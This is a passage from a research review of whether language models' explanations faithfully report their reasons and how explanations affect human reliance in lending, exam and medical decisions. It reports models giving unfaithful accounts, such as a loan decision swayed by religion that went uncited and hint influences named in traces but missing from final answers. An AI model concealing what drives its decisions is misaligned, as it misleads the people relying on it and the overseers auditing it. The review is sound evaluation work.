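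The exact percentages are uncertain. Young used a language model to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and a different automatic method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young did not check either method against human labels. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in his test, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit.

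A larger problem for practitioners is that they often don't see the full trace. Young searched for words connected with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of traces and no final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. In either case, a doctor who reads only the final answer usually won't learn that a colleague's opinion changed it.

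Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hint has to influence a model's answer before anyone can test whether the model reports that influence. A model that resists every planted hint may still give unfaithful explanations of its ordinary decisions.

### Searching ordinary decisions for unmentioned factors

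Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such explanations without planting hints. Their program works through these steps:

1. A language model reads a sample of applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it.
3. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasoning.
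4. A statistical test checks whether the factor shifts decisions in one direction.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor. The program reports the factor if it was cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the approval, and it cited religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, religion shifted the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited it in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, and they usually didn't give tone as a reason either.

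The model evaluated each version of an application only once, so some decisions would have changed by chance, and in those cases it had no hidden reason to report. But chance doesn't explain a consistent shift in one direction. A loan officer couldn't have discovered this shift, because each explanation looks reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only across many paired applications. A bank therefore has to do this kind of testing for its staff.

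### Predicting the model's next answer

If an explanation describes what the model relies on, it should help a reader predict the model's answer to a similar case. Researchers call this simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one case with its answer and predicts the answer to an altered version. For example, if a model refers a 62-year-old with chest pain and cites the pain and the patient's age, the reader predicts whether it would refer a 35-year-old with the same pain.

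*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tried counterfactual simulation with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without an explanation and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model's behaviour. The evidence for this is weak, since participants made only 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose much more. Their comments show that some found a general rule in the explanation and applied it correctly to the new question. Others changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

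Mayne and colleagues obtained more favourable results, but with language models as the readers. They tested explanations by 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

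If a reader predicts 75% of answers correctly without explanations and 82.5% with them, the gain is 7.5 ÷ 25, or 30% of the original errors. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, which means all five reader models made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the experimenters swapped the pedestrians' genders, it swerved into the men.

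Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than the replacements did, a difference they attribute to self-knowledge. But the replacements still delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so an outsider could have guessed most of what readers learned.

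*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour, which is harder to guess. In one case, Gemma 3 misread the range of numbers produced by a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The misleading variable names "max" and "min" had caused the error, which occurred in only one of 30 attempts after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak reader models predict the effects of further edits, but misled strong ones with confident and often wrong claims. The trained models did learn to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the researchers found no sign of special self-knowledge.

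The two studies may disagree because they chose different kinds of cases. Mayne and colleagues used routine decisions, where a model that cites cholesterol or salary probably uses it. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that had surprised an investigator. If this difference explains the disagreement, explanations will help least with strange failures, the failures practitioners most need to anticipate. Neither result shows how well people would do. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised language-model readers' accuracy by about 15 to 30 points on average, and people's by two points.

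### Problems with editing the input

Editing a case can produce one that would never occur. Mayne and colleagues found that changing one feature at a time in breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent patients. A model's response to an impossible patient may reveal little about how it responds to real ones. To avoid this, the researchers compared real records that differed in at most two features. But when two features differ, the tester can't tell which one changed the answer.

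The size of the edit also affects the result. In Pawar and colleagues' risk task, replacing the top-ranked passage with one about a different kind of risk changed the score about 71% of the time, compared with only 31% when the replacement was about the same kind of risk. A necessity score therefore means little unless the tester describes the edit.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that tests that edit the prompt are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves. The same prompt can give different answers, and removing a comma can change the result. A model may also ignore the edited text and answer from what it learned in training. These are good reasons to improve the tests, but not to abandon them. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of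 the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, which random variation would rarely do. Herrewijnen and colleagues also acknowledge that if an answer stays the same after the tester removes everything the explanation cited, the explanation was probably wrong.

Even a well-designed edit to the input shows only how the model behaves. If changing the applicant's postcode turns a rejection into an approval, the model may treat the postcode as a sign of income, ethnic background or house prices. A loan officer can object to the decision without knowing which, but a developer correcting the model may need to know, because removing the postcode won't help if the model can infer the same thing from the applicant's school.

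Looking inside a model doesn't yet settle whether an explanation describes the model's real reasons. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of how edits would change behaviour. The tools often detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

### Whether the decision-maker needs the true reasons

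A faithful explanation can still be useless. For example, a complete list of the thousands of small influences on a diagnosis would be accurate, but no doctor could read it during a consultation. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts. A language model can rewrite them in plain prose, but it may omit or invent causes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as reports of how the model reached its answer. A medical system might set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Peter Clark takes a similar position, as do Fok and Weld. They don't require an explanation of a single decision to be faithful. Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim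 is too strong when the reader can check the conclusion, as a doctor can check an X-ray for a fracture.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode. The loan officer can't check whether the applicant will repay. Arguments for and against the loan would help her judge the application, but she wouldn't learn from them why the model rejected it.

Checkable arguments also don't help anyone predict where the model will fail next, and they don't give the rejected applicant a true account of the decision. Both require a faithful explanation. The doctor with the X-ray mainly needs evidence she can verify, but the bank needs to know what drives its model's decisions before loan officers start using it. The bank can find out by running thousands of edited applications through the model, which no loan officer has time to do for each application.

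## Experiments with members of the public

Researchers use experiments on people to study what decision-makers, such as a bank's loan officers, do when they read a model's explanations. Tests on edited applications can't measure this. Most of the experiments use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms such as Prolific. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review relied on novices.

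Researchers recruit members of the public mainly because they need many participants. The experiments in that review averaged 309 participants, and few hospitals could spare 309 doctors. Crowd workers are also cheap. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) paid 320 people $5 each, or $1,600 in total. Because no patient or borrower suffers from a bad decision, researchers can also include as much wrong advice as they need.

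The disadvantage of using crowd workers is that they have little except the explanation to go on. A doctor who knows the disease may reject a wrong diagnosis, however well the explanation reads. Crowd workers also lose little by being wrong, and some make little effort. Raees and Papangelis report that 45% of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and that seven simulated the AI. Experiments with crowd workers can show whether an explanation changes what inexperienced people do, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often the same text would mislead a cardiologist.

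### Exam answers that people could not check

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly.

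The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. A second model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

The paper reports each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted follows from these two figures:

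wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted + 100% − 2 × accuracy

For the answer-only group, this is 60.9 + 100 − 2 × 53.8, or 53.3%. (Another table in the paper gives 54.2%, and the other groups' figures also differ slightly or not at all.)

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust | Explanation rated helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
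| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 47.3% | |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 41.9% | 56.5% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. One-sided explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

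Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their figures, the answer-only group had the highest false trust, and it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points and of right answers by 14, so false trust fell.

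People who read the full trace were just as accurate (60.4%) as those who read arguments for and against, although the paper describes the latter as the only condition that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. Those who read the full trace accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, as it often is in medicine, arguments for and against are preferable. Otherwise these results give little reason to choose between the two.

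Samples this small can't establish much more. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 95% intervals for the share accepted are wide: 37–57% with arguments on both sides, 44–64% with the answer alone, and 48–67% with a one-sided explanation. After allowing for differences between people and problems, the researchers found that people accepted significantly more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). However, this was one of 15 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 23%. The most important comparison for deciding whether to add two-sided explanations is with the answer alone, and that difference was not significant for wrong answers (p = 0.156). Reliably detecting a 7-point difference would take nearly 200 people in each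 group.

It is also unclear why two-sided explanations would help. They could be up to 500 words, twice the limit for one-sided ones, so people may have spent longer on the problem. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, without finding any in the solution. Some readers may have noticed that these objections were only hypothetical. If that is how the method works, it depends on the second model finding better objections to wrong answers than to right ones.

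Helpfulness ratings would have been a poor guide to which explanation to use. Participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, but it led them to accept more wrong answers than any other explanation did. When people found a full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. A confusing trace therefore seems to have been a useful warning. With summaries, which most commercial products show, accuracy was almost the same whether people found them helpful (57.0%) or not (58.3%).

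### Plain and persuasive wording

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people used a short table of facts to decide whether an adult earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right for roughly 67% to 76% of the pool of cases the researchers drew from. For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, mildly persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. Each of the eight groups had 40 people, and each person made 20 decisions.

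The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. They detected no difference in accuracy between the conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance rose, but only the neutral explanation increased it significantly compared with showing the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations, some of which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. A company therefore can't prevent overreliance just by telling its model to write neutrally.

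Relying more on an AI that is usually right should improve accuracy a little, as it did for the doctor with the X-rays, unless reliance grows much more when the AI is wrong. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow right advice 3 percentage points more often and wrong advice 7 points more often, their accuracy doesn't change. Something like this may have happened here. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more.

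The explanations didn't save time either. Responses were slowest with extremely persuasive explanations, although times varied a great deal. Each explanation appeared word by word, and the timer started only when the whole text was on the screen, so the recorded times exclude much of the reading. At the experiment's average display speed, a 100-word explanation would take about six seconds to appear. A practitioner with many cases would spend this extra time on each one, and in this experiment it did not improve accuracy.

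This experiment provides stronger evidence than Palod and colleagues' because it had far more participants and decisions, and the researchers specified the main tests beforehand. But participants learned the right answer after every decision, so they could notice how often GPT-4o was wrong. Loan officers rarely get that chance, since a borrower may take years to default. People without such feedback might rely on explanations differently.

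### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) obtained opposite results on two kinds of task. The participants were university students with backgrounds in science and technology, so they were probably better prepared for logic problems than most crowd workers. Participants earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

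The first experiment used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Twenty-seven students solved up to 16 puzzles, answering each three times: alone, after seeing the AI's prediction, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or, for predictions from a different model, a heatmap showing which parts of the image influenced the prediction.

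| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction improved people's accuracy without making them more confident. Adding the explanation then raised their confidence slightly with no gain in accuracy, which is the wrong direction for calibration. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, those least sure of their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who were most sure.

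A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student solved ten difficult puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. Students without AI scored 24.6%. The four groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who read Claude's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer. The overall difference in error recovery narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The advice in those two groups also came from different models, so the format may not explain the gap.

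The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions and explanations, and again the AI was right on six questions out of ten. Eighty students took part, 20 in each group. The expert explanations came from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues.

| Condition | Right advice followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
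| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is the best result for language-model explanations in any of these experiments. Accuracy was 24 points higher than with the prediction alone, and the students did better than the 60% they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. They followed more of the AI's correct advice, which added about 16 points, and corrected more of its mistakes, which added about 8, so deference can't explain the gain. Even in this group, the students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

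The evidence on error recovery is somewhat less secure than the evidence on accuracy. The figures imply that students recovered in 38 of 80 cases with ChatGPT-5's explanations, compared with 22 of 80 with the prediction alone. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that results differed between the tasks because a visual puzzle requires people to translate words back into shapes and positions, while an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words. This seems plausible and fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the passage, even if she couldn't have produced the argument herself.

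However, the model changed along with the task. ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its prompt. It solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the first experiment. For the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several answers, which warned people that the answer was uncertain, whereas ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the LSAT questions.

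The kind of question can't fully account for the difference, because one of the experiments that Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed also used law-school admission questions, and explanations didn't help there. Better explanations may be part of the reason. To test this, researchers would have to give the same students explanations from an old and a new model for the same questions.

### Sources and contradictions

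For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself, and they looked for sources to check its claims.

The researchers then tested these features on 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. They prepared its responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

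Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People given either explanations or sources reported more confidence in their answers and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The drop in follow-up questions is a drawback for explanations in particular, because readers who ask fewer questions have fewer chances to discover that an answer is wrong.

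Sources seem a good addition for doctors, who often have guidelines they can check. But the effect of sources must depend on whether people open them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on the links. A language model can also cite a source that doesn't support its claim, or one that doesn't exist.

The evidence on contradictions is weaker. People relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. These had arisen naturally rather than being added at random, so something else about those three questions may have made people rely less on the answers. An earlier fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, with 16 people in each condition, found a difference in the same direction.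 If the effect is real, editing a model's explanations for consistency could make its mistakes harder to spot.

People who are more experienced at a task may use explanations differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in a tournament. Teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. They ignored correct suggestions more often (3.9%) than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7%). Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But the researchers didn't assign the explanations at random, and systems that cite clues may differ in other ways.

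Gor and colleagues found that when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. Skilled teams were especially prone to this. Players also trusted superficial features, such as quotations, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right.

### Confidence in the AI's answers

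In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared the probability that a language model assigned to its answer with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading it and its ordinary explanation. The average calibration error was much lower for the models than for the people. On multiple-choice questions, people were mainly overconfident and often gave high ratings to wrong answers.

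The models therefore had information about their own uncertainty that their explanations didn't convey. This comparison shows that an ordinary explanation isn't enough for a reader to judge how far to rely on an answer, even when the model has a fairly good estimate of its uncertainty. It doesn't show that the explanations caused people's overconfidence, since people might have overestimated the answers' accuracy without them.

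Higher confidence is not a problem if it is justified. In *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), explanations seem to have raised both confidence and accuracy. Twenty volunteers predicted how far one member of an online community would trust another, given a network of existing trust ratings. They answered 12 of these questions both with and without a language model's step-by-step reasoning. With the reasoning, accuracy was 28.97% higher and confidence was 24.73% higher.

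Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations help people make accurate decisions, but their experiment can't show whether people understood the reasoning or just deferred to the model. Although they hid the model's final answer to encourage careful reading, step-by-step reasoning often makes the answer obvious. In their main tests, the three models that wrote the explanations got about 67% of such questions right, so people could have improved just by working out the model's answer and copying it. No group saw the model's answer without the reasoning, and the researchers didn't report separate results for questions the model got wrong. The volunteers also saw every question twice, which could have raised their scores with explanations if that version came second.

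Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment is much better evidence that an explanation can help people think, because they included a prediction-only group and reported error recovery separately.

### Pooled evidence

Individual experiments differ widely. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis count seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six with no clear effect. The count covers other ways of changing people's behaviour as well as explanations, so it doesn't show whether explanations help. Most of the positive effects come from methods that make people think harder or consult a second opinion. Some of the negative ones come from conditions such as a difficult task, rather than from attempts to improve reliance. Explanations based on similar examples or on important features are listed as having no effect.

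A count like this also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one, and treats a result that missed statistical significance as no effect. A meta-analysis avoids both problems by averaging the effect sizes and giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others of explanations that used rules or features. In that analysis, the explanations often improved decisions no more than the AI's predictions alone did. Comparing explanations with predictions alone is the right test of usefulness, but the analysis predates most experiments on text written by language models.

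The larger meta-analyses instead test whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They could include 420 papers because AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers.

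Both use Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A g of 0.53 means the average person working with AI does better than about 70% of people working alone.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

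People therefore do better with AI than without it, but on average worse than whichever of the two is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who know less than the AI seem to override it too often when it is right, or in the wrong cases. The second row of the 2026 column is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

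The 2026 analysis also found that AI improved on people's unaided performance by more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result is hard to interpret because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The baseline is also people with no AI, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say that they can't establish causes. They report no similar link between explanations and whether people working with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone.

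Crowd workers also benefited less from AI than other participants did in an exploratory analysis (p < 0.001). They may make less effort or know too little to use good advice well. If professionals benefit more, experiments with crowd workers will underestimate how much AI can help professionals, but this finding doesn't show whether professionals would also catch more of the AI's mistakes.

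## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Doctors may be harder to mislead than crowd workers. Two large experiments tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Radiologists became more accurate when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step, but primary care physicians did no better with a written explanation than with the prediction alone.

### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

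In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. The cases came from a quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Three groups received advice from GPT-4, and a fourth worked without AI.

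| | Short answer | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Cases GPT-4 got right, out of 20 | 15 | 13 (first on the list) | 16 |
| Accuracy compared with no AI, in points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

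The last two rows contain ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

The comparison with the short answer is the fairer test of the explanation's usefulness, and it showed a gain of 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Some of the short answers gave a brief reason, so the experiment compared long explanations with short ones rather than with no explanation at all.

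The step-by-step text may also have been closer to a justification written after the answer than to a reasoning trace. In the paper's example, GPT-4 names the diagnosis in its first sentence and then lists the findings that support it.

### Better explanations or better advice

GPT-4 was right in 16 cases when it explained its answer step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. One case is 5% of the total, so the extra right answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. It probably accounts for less, since some radiologists would have got that case right anyway.

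Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. The first was a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step explanation as with the short answer (p = 0.016).

Second, they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with short answers and 77.6% without AI, and the explanations had no significant effect. This test is weak because the percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases, almost certainly ones GPT-4 got right, and accuracy was already near 90% with short answers, which left little room for improvement.

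Other adjustments shrink the advantage or make it less certain. When the researchers controlled for the radiologists' experience and skills, they reported a 7.0-point gap that was no longer significant (p = 0.081). However, the paper prints the same numbers for two different comparisons. Controlling for decision time and text length reduced the gap to 2.5 points, but this may overcorrect, because step-by-step explanations are longer by nature.

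Step-by-step explanations probably helped radiologists somewhat, because they accepted right advice more often than with short answers. They followed wrong advice about as often with either format, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude in their abstract that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The radiologists also didn't seem to check the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was incorrect.

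Radiologists recovered from GPT-4's errors least often when they saw the ranked list. They accepted its first suggestion in most of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. This is surprising because doctors list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. The list may also have been more one-sided than it looked. In the paper's example, GPT-4's output describes the first diagnosis as the best fit and gives reasons against the other four. In Palod and colleagues' study, arguments for and against helped participants, and these included a case against the model's own answer.

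The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied by format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so no format achieved complementary performance.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

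In the first of their two studies, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers supplied predictions from their own image classifier and chose the photographs so that exactly ten predictions were right. Some people saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. GPT-4V was told to explain the classifier's prediction, so it gave reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

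| Change in accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations did the most good when the AI was right and the most damage when it was wrong. Their overall effect depends on how often the AI is right:

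overall change = AI accuracy × gain when right − (1 − AI accuracy) × loss when wrong

At the experiment's AI accuracy of 83.3%, the net gain is 11.2 − 3.5 = 7.7 points with written explanations and 7.2 − 2.4 = 4.8 points with the prediction alone. The gain is therefore about 3 points larger with explanations, which is easy to miss in accounts that stress the 21-point loss.

Explanations stop helping overall when the AI is right less than about 58% of the time. They add 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtract 6.5 when it is wrong, so at 58% the two effects cancel out. But an AI that inaccurate would do lay people harm even without explanations. By the same calculation, lay people need an AI that is right at least 61% of the time with explanations, or 63% without them, to do better than they would alone. If these rates held for other AIs, any AI accurate enough to help lay people would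 help them more with explanations.

This treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they aren't. Over 12 photographs, explanations add about 0.48 correct decisions when the AI is right and lose 0.13 when it is wrong. They stop being worthwhile if the average harm from each lost decision is more than about 3.7 times the harm avoided by each added one. The harm from a missed melanoma could easily exceed that ratio. Almost all the improvement from AI came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, compared with an insignificant 0.5 points on melanomas.

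The break-even point of 58% could also be well off, because neither the 4.8-point benefit of explanations over the prediction alone nor the 6.5-point harm is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.183 and p = 0.108 in the adjusted analysis). Xu and colleagues did find, with p-values of about 0.03, that the AI's correctness mattered more to people who read explanations.

One wrong prediction shows how people were misled. The classifier called an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this diagnosis with the observation "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader could confirm from the photograph that the mole was lopsided and feel that she had checked the diagnosis.

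Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they could support a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained roughly 11 points more from written explanations than from heatmaps, and 9 more than from similar images. Xu and colleagues conclude that lay people struggle to judge whether a written explanation is reliable. They may be right, but the dermatologists often disagreed too (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness). Some good explanations will therefore have been rated poor, which makes quality seem to matter less than it does.

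### Primary care physicians

In the second study, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition and typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

| Improvement in accuracy, in points | First diagnosis right | Any of the three right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
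| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that the difference between the prediction and the written explanation isn't significant. The estimated loss from the explanation is 8.1 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 20.7 to a gain of 4.4. So the experiment gives no reason to expect explanations to improve accuracy, but it doesn't prove that they do harm.

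Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the format, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient. The accuracy figures alone can't support this conclusion. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's is also following bad advice, but her accuracy doesn't change. To measure resilience, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer, as Spitzer and colleagues did with radiologists.

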